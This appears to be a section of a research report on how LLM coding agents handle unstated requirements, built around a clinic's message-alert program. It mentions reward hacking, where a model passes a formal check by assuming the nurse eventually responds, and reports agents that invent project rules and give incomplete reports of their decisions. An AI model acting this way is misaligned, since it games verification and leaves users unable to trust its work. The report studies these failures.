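A program that texted the same nurse every ten minutes would satisfy the assertion, so a fuller version would also check who receives each text. Naziri and colleagues illustrate this kind of gap with a test that checks only whether a sorted list is in order, which a sorting function that drops half the numbers would pass. The 45-minute deadline needs a separate assertion. The alert test also calls `check_timeouts` itself every minute, so it would miss a fault that stops the real program from doing so, such as a main loop stuck waiting for a reply from the language model.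 A monitor on another machine could catch that fault.

### Language models as authors of tests and specifications

Few clinics employ anyone who writes TLA+ or property-based tests, but recent language models can write useful property-based tests. Naziri and colleagues ran two tools on ten programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the GCC compiler and cronie, which runs jobs at scheduled times. Proptest-AI gives a model the documentation for one feature and prompts it to write tests. Agentic-PBT has a coding agent also read the code, run the tests it writes and revise those that raise false alarms.

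Many of the failures were still false alarms. With Claude Opus 5, the researchers judged 9 of 30 sampled failures from Agentic-PBT to be real faults, and 4 of 30 from Proptest-AI. In a separate bug hunt with Agentic-PBT, they checked the candidates themselves before reporting 180. When the paper appeared, maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected three. Other people had independently reported 44 of the 109. The tool's developers had earlier run it with the older Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 Python modules, producing 984 reports. They reviewed 50 of the higher-ranked ones and judged 28 to be real.

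Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. In the others, the program ran normally but returned a wrong result. A test can detect this kind of bug only if it specifies the correct result. A missing escalation path also raises no error.

The cronie tests come closest to the clinic's problem. In one, the agent generated random schedules and time windows of up to five days, wrote its own 92-line model of the manual's rules, and compared the model's job times with those from the tested command. It found that a job due every second day from Sunday also appeared on a Monday. The command accepts a start time as input, so the test did not have to wait for days to pass. However, the test only checks how job times are calculated and does not involve alerts, acknowledgements or people.

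Formal specifications have proved much harder for models. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) gave six models written descriptions of 100 systems and ran the resulting TLA+ through the TLC model checker. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ in 87% of cases but passed the model checker in only 16%. Much of that gap came from names that did not match a configuration file the models could not see. When the researchers supplied the names, Opus's pass rate rose to 26%. Without the names, the pass rate across the three strongest models fell from 25% on basic systems to 2% on harder ones. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

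Two other papers report similar results. *TLA-Prover* (2026) reports that untuned models passed the checker in 8.6% of attempts, and that a model trained for the task met a stricter standard on 9 of 30 problems. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on 205 specifications and found that coding models consistently did worse than general ones, apparently because they carried over habits from mainstream programming languages.

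Even a pass can mean very little. Bisharat and colleagues examined the 30 passing specifications from the three strongest models. Nine never left their initial state, and another nine were checked only for whether their variables held the right type of data. A specification of the clinic in which the alert stays "new" forever would also satisfy the rule "the program never closes an urgent alert that nobody has acknowledged".

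Models seem to have particular trouble with liveness. Cheng and colleagues had four models from 2025 write TLA+ descriptions of eleven real systems, such as locks and the protocols that keep copies of a database consistent. They checked the descriptions against the benchmark's rules. The descriptions violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties. Missing or incorrect fairness assumptions were a significant cause, although other errors often stopped a check before fairness could affect the result.

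For the clinic, omitting a fairness assumption about `Send` would cause a false alarm, which somebody would investigate, but adding one about `Acknowledge` would produce a false pass because it assumes that the nurse will eventually respond. None of these studies counted how often models make such assumptions about people. *TLA-Prover* warns that training a model for formal verification can lead to reward hacking, in which the model finds ways to pass without doing the task. A model could easily do this by adding a fairness assumption about the nurse.

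All these methods check only a rule that someone has thought to write, and the person who asks for the program may not think of it. Naziri and colleagues found that 78% of Agentic-PBT's properties came from documentation, 14% from code and 0.9% apparently from the model's general knowledge. The tool's prompt encourages this with the instruction "Only test properties that the code is explicitly claiming to have", so the figures don't show what a model would do if asked to look for missing rules. On the clinic's original code, the tool would probably test that urgent messages produce a text and routine ones go to the folder, but it would have no stated deadline to check.

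## Experiments on what people leave out of prompts

The clinic asked for a program that sorts messages and notifies the nurse on duty about urgent ones. A receptionist given the same instruction would probably look for another nurse if the first did not reply, even if nobody had told her to. People left gaps like this in instructions long before language models existed, and researchers have since measured how such gaps affect generated code.

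### Why requests describe the normal case

Miller (1981), in *Natural language programming*, asked 14 college students with no computing experience to imagine that they were file clerks and write instructions for a new colleague. One task was to list every employee over 50 who earned more than eight dollars an hour. Miller reports that exception detection "never occurred" in the 84 sets of instructions the students wrote. When they wrote a condition, they gave the "if" and left out what to do otherwise. They thought the tasks needed little explanation, yet they omitted more steps as the searches became harder. The whole group left out one step on each of the two simplest tasks and 54 on the most complex search. None of the tasks mentioned a missing or faulty record, so the students had little reason to think about exceptions.

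Miller then showed about two dozen other people a fragment that said to check whether a person is over 50 and write down his name. When asked what to do if the person was younger, nearly all said to go on to the next person, because that is "what one would always do in this kind of situation". The check was informal, but it suggests that incomplete instructions usually work between people because the reader supplies the missing branch from experience. As a result, the writer never finds out it was missing.

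Requirements engineering, the study of how to establish what software must do, calls such unspoken know-how tacit knowledge. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), experts leave out what they consider common sense, and people cannot consciously describe some of what they do at work. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) notes that trained interviewers can also fail to draw this knowledge out. It is less clear how often this causes trouble. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), an interview study at 12 companies, lists tacit knowledge among the difficulties, but the earlier studies it uses for comparison had not identified it.

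None of these works examined escalation, so applying them to the clinic is an inference. Its staff probably deal with unanswered messages several times a week by walking down the corridor or phoning someone else, and they probably don't think of this as part of sorting messages. The person writing the request may also be a practice manager who is never on call. Both explanations seem plausible, but nobody appears to have tested them.

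People also leave out details that are in front of them. Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, studied more than 900 students in an introductory programming course. Each student saw a picture of a small task, with example inputs and outputs, and had to describe it to GPT-4o mini, which could not see the picture. The researchers examined 1,286 first prompts that produced incorrect code. Depending on the task, 63% to 94% of them did not say what type of value the function should return, if any. The researchers attribute the omissions partly to students relying on the model to infer the details. One student wrote that the model "managed to fill in the gaps".

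Many of the omissions were probably harmless, because students whose prompts left out more needed few or no extra messages to reach a solution. The researchers did not record whether prompts mentioned exceptions. The students also had tests that showed when the code was wrong, while the clinic has no such test for the case where a nurse doesn't answer.

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, call a task description incomplete if it does not define a response to every kind of input in every situation that can occur. The clinic's request is incomplete by that definition. One of their example tasks was to compute the volume of a triangular prism. When the description left out "triangular", the model wrote a function that expected the user to supply the area of the base. Across two sets of programming tasks, incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory descriptions lowered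 the share of correct programs by 20 to 40 percentage points. The models also could not reliably tell these descriptions from clear ones, though newer models may do better.

Having a model write the requirements first doesn't necessarily fill the gaps. *Think Like an Engineer* (2025) describes a test in which a tool repeatedly turned a one-sentence request for a children's history game into requirements. The test covered only this one app, but 72.7% of the results lacked edge cases, and most scenarios ignored errors and alternative sequences of events.

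### Requiring people to write the rules down

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether people get better code if they have to state the rules before prompting. They recruited 72 people who had taken courses in requirements engineering and assigned each person one of two Python tasks. One program had to suggest free meeting times around a day's existing appointments, and the other had to check whether limited resources could satisfy a list of requests. The researchers deliberately left some rules out of both task descriptions.

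The researchers randomly assigned participants to three equal groups, balanced for experience. The first group could start prompting at once. The second had to fill in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third had a longer template with headings for invariants (rules that must hold in every run), prohibited behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules. Everyone used the free version of ChatGPT-4o, wrote at least five tests and confirmed that the code passed them. The researchers then ran each program through 33 hidden tests based on the task description and on plausible rules for that kind of software.

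Programs from the first group failed an average of 21.5 of the 33 tests. The short template reduced failures by 8.7%, and the full template reduced them by 47.2%. But only one of the 24 programs written with the full template passed every test. The other rows of the table show the share of tests failed in each category.

| | No template | Short template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
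| Invariants | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Constraints | 76.5% | 71.1% | 51.4% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Edge cases | 48.2% | 47.9% | 31.0% |
| Tie-breaking | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |

The difference between the groups was highly significant in a simple comparison. A second analysis, adjusted for the task, estimated that the full template cut failures by 52%, with a wide range of 7% to 76%. This result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The evidence that the template reduces failures is fairly convincing, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

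Participants with no template also overestimated the share of hidden tests their code would pass by about 23 percentage points, even though they had tested the code. Those who used the full template underestimated their share by about 22 points. Listing edge cases may have reminded them how much could still go wrong.

### Exception handling and tie-breaking

Two elements in the study resemble escalation logic. Exception handling defines what a program does when something goes wrong, and a tie-breaking rule defines which of several valid outcomes comes first. The odds of passing a hidden test were 1.48 times as high when a participant's specification contained exception handling and 1.99 times as high when it contained tie-breaking rules. Invariants and prohibited behaviour were each associated with odds 2.62 times as high.

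These ratios do not show what each element contributed, because they may mostly reflect which template a participant used. Invariants and prohibited behaviour have identical ratios and margins of error, probably because the full template required both and so the same participants wrote them. Acceptance criteria had a ratio of 0.37, which would mean that they made programs worse. Onagh and Nayebi suggest that harder specifications contained more of them, but a simpler explanation may be that the short template has a heading for acceptance criteria and the full one, as printed, does not.

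Programs were slightly more likely to fail on edge cases when their specifications mentioned exception handling. The researchers recorded only whether a specification mentioned it, so "show an error message" counted as much as a complete rule. Tie-breaking failures were already rare, and the short template was enough to eliminate them. If that result carried over to the clinic, one sentence about which messages come first might be enough to produce priority routing.

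The 15-minute rule for unanswered alerts is better classed as an invariant, the category in which failures fell the most. However, neither task in the experiment required a program to wait for a person, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT-4o would have implemented such a rule correctly.

The setting also limits how far the results apply to a clinic. The tasks took under an hour, and the participants had learned in class what an invariant is. The full template's headings closely match the categories of the hidden tests, so the template may have directed people to the rules the researchers planned to check. The researchers attribute the benefit to the work of specifying, including the planning it involves, and do not claim that the wording alone produced it. The number and length of people's prompts did not explain the benefit.

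Participants with the full template mentioned only 60% of its contents in their prompts, so a rule written in the template did not always reach the model. Across both template groups, participants who included more of their template in their prompts had fewer failures (14.1 compared with 19.5), but the difference was not significant after adjustment.

In a second phase, participants had to add a new rule, such as a ban on Friday meetings that start after 15:00. Adding the rule broke existing behavior in four of the 24 programs written with the full template and in two of the 24 in each of the other groups. Eight broken programs are too few to show whether a fuller specification makes later changes riskier, a risk that would matter to a clinic that adds a timeout after an incident.

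### Asking for reliability in general

The clinic could instead add a general phrase such as "handle errors properly". Pereira (2026) tested such requirements in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, using GPT-5.4 on 164 small Python problems. One version of the prompt had a single line about error handling. Another had a paragraph based on ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, and a third had the same content as structured data.

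With no quality requirement in the prompt, the model wrote 0.02 exception-handling statements per ten lines of code. A one-line requirement raised this to 0.99, and a paragraph-long one to 1.18. The model almost never added exception handling unasked, although many of the problems may not have needed any.

The extra code did not help the programs pass their tests. On an extended set of tests, the pass rate was 83.4% with no requirement, 81.0% with the single line, 78.4% with the structured data and 76.0% with the paragraph. Fuller requirements for speed, readability and clean code did not reliably affect correctness. Pereira also cites an earlier benchmark, RobuNFR, which found that adding quality requirements lowered pass rates by up to 39%.

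A lower pass rate does not necessarily mean worse software. The tests compare a function's output with an exact expected answer, so a program that rejects a bad input can fail a test whose expected answer is a number. Pereira considers this the most likely reason for the drop. But if developers choose their prompts by pass rate, they will tend to drop the requirements that made the code more cautious.

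For the clinic, "handle errors properly" would not be enough in any case, because a text that nobody answers raises no error.

Longer prompts can also make a coding agent less successful. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) compared 12 prompts for one agent that built features for mobile apps. Overly detailed prompts reduced the share of completed tasks from 10% to 4%. The agent passed significantly more individual tests with a prompt that emphasised defensive programming than with another prompt, although it completed the same number of tasks with both. Adding the few rules the software needs seems better than adding general advice, although nobody has compared the two for alerting software.

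### Clear rules about time can still fail

Even a clearly stated rule may not end up in the code. In *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) had two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write four games in Java from 74 requirements. The researchers then added "smells", flaws in wording that may cause misunderstandings. In a dice game, for example, they replaced an exact winning score with the phrase "sufficient to win". A clinic that asks for a "prompt" response to urgent messages makes the same kind of mistake.

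Programs generally passed fewer tests as the number of smells grew, but none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study used only five levels of smells per game, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

The results for the clearly worded requirements are more relevant to timeouts. In the Snake game, GPT-4o passed 71.4% of the tests in each of five runs, and DeepSeek-V3 passed 64.3%. Both models failed on some of the same kinds of behaviour every time, including timed events. Vague wording cannot explain this, because these requirements had no smells. The study doesn't establish that timing was the cause, and moving a snake in a game is quite different from handling an unanswered text. Still, the results give the clinic a reason to use a simulated clock to test any timeout it requests.

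### The clinic request, rewritten

The short template would probably not have helped the clinic. Under acceptance criteria, a manager might write "Given an urgent message, when it arrives, then the nurse on duty receives a text", which the original program already does on a quiet day. Under assumptions, she might write "The nurse has her phone with her". She would then have recorded the design's weak point without asking for any code to deal with it.

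The version below uses the headings of the full template.

```
Constructed for illustration.

Goal: Get every urgent patient message to someone who will act on it.
Inputs: Text messages from patients, sometimes many at once.
Outputs: Texts to staff and a folder of routine messages.
Functional requirements: Label each message urgent, unclear or routine.
  Text urgent and unclear messages to staff, who press "I have this"
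  to take one.
Constraints: Contact the nurse first, then the second nurse, then the
  physician on call.
Invariants: Within 5 minutes of each text, someone has taken the message
  or the program has contacted the next person.
Negative requirements: Never close an urgent or unclear message that
  nobody has taken.
Edge cases: If the classifier fails or gives any other answer, label the
  message unclear. If the physician does not respond within 5 minutes,
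  tell the patient that nobody has read the message and give the
  emergency number.
Tie-breaking rules: Handle urgent messages first, then unclear ones, then
  routine ones. Within each group, take the oldest first.
```

The invariant requires a timeout, and the tie-breaking rule requires priority routing. A programmer or a model could translate those two lines as follows.

```python
# Constructed for illustration; not the output of any model.
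ORDER = {"urgent": 0, "unclear": 1, "routine": 2}

def take_next():                        # from the tie-breaking rule
    message = min(queue, key=lambda m: (ORDER[m.label], m.arrived))
    queue.remove(message)
    return message

def check_timeouts(now):                # from the invariant
    for message in open_messages:       # "I have this" removes a message
        if now - message.last_text >= 5 * 60:
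            if message.people_left:
                text_next_person(message, now)
            else:
                tell_patient_once(message)
```

`take_next` replaces `queue.pop(0)` in the original program. The main loop would have to call `check_timeouts` every few seconds, because checking only once a minute could delay the next text by almost a minute. The last branch comes from the second edge case. The first edge case replaces the fail-open default, so a reply such as "I cannot tell" now leads to a text.

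The headings did not supply these rules, so whoever filled in the template had to know that nurses miss texts. A manager who had not thought of this could write "The program texts every urgent message to the nurse" as the invariant, and the original program would satisfy it. A template for alerting software could include the question "What should happen if nobody responds, and after how many minutes?" A manager could answer that without knowing what an invariant is, but no experiment seems to have tried such a template.

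## Experiments on coding agents: infer the missing requirement or ask

Even with Onagh and Nayebi's template, the clinic's manager has to think of the missing rule herself. A coding agent could instead infer that the program needs a timeout, or ask her what should happen when nobody responds. Several benchmarks from 2026 test how well agents do one or the other.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, first checked how often real requests leave something out. Annotators read 100 sessions between people and coding agents, averaging 17 user messages each. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction omitted requirements that the task turned out to need. The annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements users added later by drawing on the session so far, including error messages and results. Some of these could therefore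 not have been inferred at the start. The other 48% had to come from the user.

### Requirements that the user does not know

Liu and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the reply has been lost. If the agent does exactly what the owner asked, it will charge many customers twice. It can avoid this by reading the logs first and checking whether an order has already gone through before charging again. The owner didn't mention the lost replies because he doesn't know what the logs show.

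Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks built on this pattern. Each task has five requirements, and the owner's first message covers at most two of them. In 39% of tasks it covers none. The agent can discover the rest from the project's code and records, by running experiments, or by questioning the owner. The owner is played by a language model that is given only part of the information and replies "I do not know" to questions that go beyond it. If the work fails, the owner describes a visible consequence, such as an order charged twice, and the agent can try again, up to four submissions in total.

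The researchers ran each model under three conditions. In the literal condition, they prompted the agent to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification and infer nothing more. In the partial condition, they gave the agent the same first message, but their prompt described the owner's messages as evidence that might be incomplete or wrong about causes. The full condition used the same prompt as the partial condition and stated all five requirements. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent's work met all five.

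| | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, after four | Full, first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |
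| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |

All eight models could do most of the tasks when given written requirements, but their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they had only the owner's first message.

Telling the agent to treat the message as evidence raised the share of individual requirements met at the first submission by 16 to 34 points over the literal condition. However, the literal prompt explicitly forbids inference, which an ordinary prompt doesn't do, so the comparison doesn't show how much such an instruction would add to an agent's normal behaviour.

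Most of the later improvement came from the owner's complaints. Once the owner complained about a missing requirement, the models met it in the next submission 37% to 59% of the time. They met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before anyone complained. In the clinic, the first complaint might come from a patient whose message nobody answered.

The models also handled missing requirements much better in software tasks than in research tasks. In the partial condition, they achieved 56% to 81% of their full-information score on software, compared with 30% to 66% on research. Liu and colleagues explain that a missing software requirement tends to show up when the agent runs the program. A missing research requirement, such as an experimental control, causes no error, so the agent has to find it by reading the records. A missing timeout is a software requirement, but it causes no error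 either. The clinic's program runs normally even when the nurse is away from the phone.

### Why the runs failed

The researchers examined 100 failed runs from the partial condition, including some by four small open models. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a documented project rule with one it had made up, and kept the made-up rule through later submissions. In 21, the agent's own test run printed the violation, but the agent never fixed it. In another 11, the agent fixed only the instance that the owner had complained about. In ten, it followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it, and in five, it never ran the test that would have settled the matter. In another 24, the agent got stuck in a loop or otherwise broke down, mostly in runs by the small models.

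In 72 of the 100 runs, the agent mishandled evidence or failed to look for it. None of the three models tested completed more tasks when the agent wrote a plan before coding, and the agents often stopped exploring too early.

One task is fairly close to alerting software. The owner wants a nightly check of server settings that produces a queue for the duty operator to work through at seven each morning. He mentions that the operator stopped opening an earlier script's reports after it listed every service as changed. The requirements he doesn't state include keeping one row for each continuing problem and opening a new row when a resolved problem returns. GPT-5.6-Luna met one of the five requirements at first and all five after three complaints. GPT-5.6-Sol met two and made no further progress, twice resubmitting its work unchanged.

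None of the five requirements covers what should happen if the operator doesn't open the queue, although the owner's message describes exactly that. An agent could therefore get full marks for a program with no escalation path.

TiGanEval also guarantees that every missing requirement has left some trace in the project. The clinic is asking for a new program, so there is no log of missed texts. An agent would have to infer the need for a timeout from general knowledge about nurses and phones, which the benchmark does not test.

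### What counts as a good question

An agent that can't infer a requirement can ask about it. The benchmarks that study this differ in what they reward.

In SWE-Clar, the benchmark based on freelance jobs, the agent first questions a simulated client. Li and colleagues then give a copy of the agent about five questions on what the client wants, and a judge model compares its answers with the client's actual requirements. The benchmark does not grade the questions the agent asked the client. GPT-6 Astra's answers scored 87.5% and Claude Fable 5.1's scored 84.3%. Astra's software passed every acceptance test in 67% of tasks, and Fable's did so in 60%.

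The researchers also measured how much asking helped two cheaper models. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could question the client, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking left 38% of the gap between having no answers and having the complete requirements open for Luna, and 48% for Flash. One likely reason is that the agents stopped asking too soon. By the end of a conversation, they had obtained full details of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. The simulated client answers only what the agent asks, so an agent that never asked about unanswered alerts would hear nothing about them.

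When the same two models could keep asking questions while they wrote the code, their success rates fell to 26% and 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with the client's latest answers. For the clinic, this is a reason to ask about the nurse before writing any code.

Some of SWE-Clar's requirements concern failure handling. In one, a search with no matches must return an empty list instead of an error, and in another, the program must reject malformed data. None of the paper's examples includes an urgent case or a person who fails to respond.

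*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for deciding which questions an agent should ask, defines a good question more strictly. The question must concern what the program has to do, the request must not already answer it, and different answers must lead to different behaviour. To check the last condition, the method takes two plausible answers, has a model write three programs for each, and runs all six on the same seven or more inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, two or more programs in each group agree with each other and the two groups give different results.

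The researchers tested CONTRA on 419 incomplete programming requests and 80 complete ones. Each incomplete request had a list of key questions. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself what to ask, 59% of its questions matched the lists, but it asked only 15% of the key questions. With CONTRA, 50% of its questions matched, and it asked 37% of the key questions. The share of final programs that passed their tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked 6% of the key questions when it ran on a small open model.

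CONTRA might discard the question about the nurse. Suppose one answer is "text the second nurse" and the other is "do nothing". If each test input is just a patient message, programs written for either answer will send the same text to the same phone. They behave differently only in a test where time passes and nobody responds. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that failing the check does not prove that two programs behave alike, but the method still drops the question.

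*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a third benchmark, makes three incomplete versions of each of 750 short programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical condition or replacing a precise term with a vague one. It counts a question as good if it recovers the missing information, and it also counts how many turns the agent needs. The best of eleven models, GPT5-Coder, recovered 95% of the missing conditions in an average of 1.5 turns, while CodeLlama-70B recovered 39%. All eleven date from 2025 or earlier. The missing information can include an edge case, but the problems are tasks such as sorting a list, and none involves a person waiting for something.

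Asking isn't possible at all in *SWE-RPG*, which tests agents working alone on 163 bug fixes and new features from existing Python and Java projects. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, interviewed ten experienced engineers about the information that requests most often lack and derived six categories from their answers:

- what the change should do, and how far it extends
- business meaning
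- technical context
- interfaces and protocols
- code structure and naming
- the meaning of data structures

They then wrote an average of 4.5 question-and-answer pairs per task about details the request left implicit. For example, a pair for a bug in importing one type of file specifies that the fix must not change how other types are imported.

The agents completed an average of 31.5% of tasks, and the best combination of agent and model completed 49.7%. A judge model traced each failure to the earliest stage where the agent went wrong. For most combinations, the most common cause was a missed requirement, which accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs. None of the six categories drawn from the engineers' answers is specifically about failure handling or urgency, though a point about either could fall under another category, such as technical context.

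### Four ways to handle the clinic's request

An agent that builds only what the clinic asked for would return something like the original program. This policy is better than the literal scores in TiGanEval suggest. The clinic knows what it will get, and nobody has to review or maintain code that nobody requested. Unrequested behaviour can also cause problems. A rule that texts a physician at night may break an agreement about who is on call, and it may be unnecessary if a receptionist already checks for unanswered messages. But building only what was asked relies on the manager to notice what the program leaves out, and she is unlikely to notice when the program reports no error and passes its test.

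Another policy is to infer what the clinic needs and build it. This seems reasonable, since a good receptionist would fill the gap and the manager can't ask for something she hasn't thought of. The agent can infer some of the clinic's requirements. Nurses may be with patients or have dead phones, so the program needs a limit on how long it waits, and because a patient may have chest pain, that limit can't be an hour. But the agent can't infer who is second on call, what that person's number is or whether the rota changes at weekends. If it guesses, it may build an escalation path that looks complete but texts somebody who left the clinic last year. This would be an example of the most common error in the TiGanEval audit, inventing a rule where the organisation has a real one.

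If the manager knows the answer, the agent could settle the matter by asking her first. She would need perhaps a minute to answer "Who should the program text if the nurse does not respond, and after how many minutes?" SWE-Clar suggests that such questions can turn failure into success on a large share of tasks. The benchmark probably overstates the benefit, because its simulated client has the complete requirements and a second model checks every reply before the agent sees it.

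A real manager may reply that she doesn't know, or that the nurse always has her phone. The second answer is worse, because the agent may then drop the timeout based on a mistaken belief. When TiGanEval's simulated owner can't answer, he tells the agent to look in the project, but the clinic's rota may be on paper in the staff room. A vaguer question, such as "Do you want error handling?", would get a yes that doesn't tell the agent what to build.

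The remaining policy is to build a cautious default, such as a timeout with a short limit, and tell the user what the agent assumed. Work doesn't stop, the manager can change the setting, and she learns about a problem she might never have considered. This depends on a clear explanation, which agents seldom give in their own reports. Fang and colleagues had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, make 40 small changes to existing projects and then examined the 70 decisions it reported. Only 2.9% of the entries explained what the request had left open, what the agent had chosen and what else it could have done. A plugin based on CONTRA raised that share to 46.3%. Of the 262 decisions the plugin listed, 116 came from an independent review of the code and were missing from the agent's own report.

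In one demonstration, a user asked a coding agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library. The agent added it and reported that Brotli was included when available. It did not explain that the feature needs a newer version of another package than the library requires, so for some users the program would silently fall back to the older formats. The user had not said whether to require the newer version, warn people or accept the fallback.

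The cautious default is also not always obvious. A shorter time limit brings in a second person sooner but results in more texts, and staff who receive too many may stop reading them, as the operator in the TiGanEval task did.

For the clinic, combining the policies looks better than using any one alone. The agent can infer that a timeout is needed, choose a default length, and ask the manager who the second contact should be. If the manager isn't available, the program can require an answer.

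```python
# Constructed for illustration; not the output of any model.
WAIT_MINUTES = 5              # assumed; the request gives no limit
CONTACTS = [nurse_on_duty]    # the clinic must add a second person

def start():
    if len(CONTACTS) < 2:
        raise SystemExit("Who gets urgent messages if the nurse does "
                         "not respond? Add that person to CONTACTS.")
    run()
```

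The agent's note to the manager could then read: "Your request did not say what should happen if the nurse does not respond. The program texts a second person after five minutes. It could also alert everyone on duty at once." This note covers the three points that most of Claude Code's reports lacked. A manager in a hurry could still defeat the check by entering the nurse twice. Refusing to start is also a bad default for a program the clinic already relies on, because an update could leave the clinic with no alerts.

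### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple rule for choosing between asking and assuming compares expected harm with the cost of asking. Let p be the chance that the answer would change what the program does, H the harm if the agent builds the wrong thing, and C the cost of interrupting the user. The agent should ask when

p × H > C

Suppose the agent is unsure what to call the folder for routine messages. If there is a 50% chance that the manager would prefer another name, and renaming the folder takes a minute, guessing wastes half a minute on average. Answering a question would take the manager two minutes, so the agent should just pick a name.

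Existing work measures parts of this rule. CONTRA checks whether an answer could change the program's behaviour, and ClarEval counts turns, a rough measure of C. The Claude Code plugin partly accounts for H by ranking decisions partly on how easily the user can reverse them. But the benchmark scores do not weight requirements by harm, so a missed emergency lowers an agent's score no more than a badly formatted number.

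H is the hard term to estimate for the clinic. At nine messages an hour, 5% of them urgent, the example clinic receives about 900 urgent messages in a year of 250 eight-hour days. If the nurse misses one urgent message in 100, and one in 50 of the patients whose messages she misses comes to serious harm, there are 0.18 cases a year, or about one every five and a half years. But these rates are invented, and an agent has no better ones to use. If she misses one in 20 and one in ten of those patients is seriously harmed, there are 4.5 cases a year. If she misses one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 is harmed, there is one case every 11,000 years, a rate 50,000 times lower.

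Even the low estimate would justify the question. If preventing one serious harm is worth a million dollars, the expected loss is about 90 dollars a year, and two minutes of a manager's time costs much less than that. But the same arithmetic would also justify questions about a lost phone signal, a full disk, a nurse who presses the button by mistake and dozens of other rare failures. No manager will answer fifty questions, so the agent has to rank them, and the ranking depends on numbers it cannot estimate. The agent can easily treat a very small chance as zero or record the harm as "a late text". The manager also notices an interruption immediately, while a patient may suffer the harm many months later.

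Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model deciding whether to infer or ask should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. Unless those consequences would be too serious, it should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help. This is close to the formula above, with the cautious default as the normal case, and has the same difficulty with rare harm.

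Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should meet standards that users leave unstated and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. In one of its examples, a user wants one bug fixed, and Claude should point out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. By analogy, Claude should at least mention the missing timeout to the clinic. The advice to ask may not apply, however, because "notifies the nurse on duty about the urgent ones" has only one obvious meaning, and nothing in the wording suggests a missing rule.

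## Coding benchmarks: what their tests reward and what they cannot see

An agent that built exactly what the clinic asked for, with no timeout and no second contact, would probably do well on a typical coding benchmark. Each task pairs a written description of a program with tests that run the model's program and compare its results with the expected ones. The model sees the description but usually not the tests. A task normally counts as solved only if the program passes every test, and the pass rate is the share of tasks solved.

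The clinic's original program passes a test with one clearly urgent message and one routine message. A version that texts a second nurse after five minutes would also pass, so a benchmark built on that test would give both the same score. If another test ran for ten simulated minutes and still required exactly one text, the version with the timeout would fail.

### How complete the task texts are

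*RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares the size of existing benchmarks. In HumanEval, one of the best known, the target programs average 11.5 lines and each task averages 7.7 tests. MBPP, another common benchmark, averages 3.0 tests per task. That may be enough for a function that sorts a list, but it leaves little room to test behaviour that the task description doesn't mention.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* that most benchmarks also assume each task text has only one intended meaning. To test models without that assumption, they made four unclear versions of each of 1,304 short programming tasks. One version leaves out a necessary detail. For example, a task might ask for the product of a number's digits without saying whether to use all of them or only the odd ones, so the answer for 3526 could be 180 or 15. GPT-4's performance fell by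 more than 30% on the unclear texts, and when models were given the same text again, they often wrote programs that behaved differently. GPT-4 is an old model, but the most advanced models in the study had the largest drops.

Yang and colleagues call a piece of text ambiguous if two plausible readings give different outputs for at least one input. The clinic's request could mean "text the nurse once" or "keep texting people until someone responds". As with the question that CONTRA might discard, the two readings give different outputs only if the input includes a period when nobody responds.

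The study also excludes ambiguity from implied intentions or assumptions, because this rarely appears in descriptions of single functions. The missing timeout is best described as an implied assumption, so even a benchmark built from unclear requests does not cover the clinic's problem.

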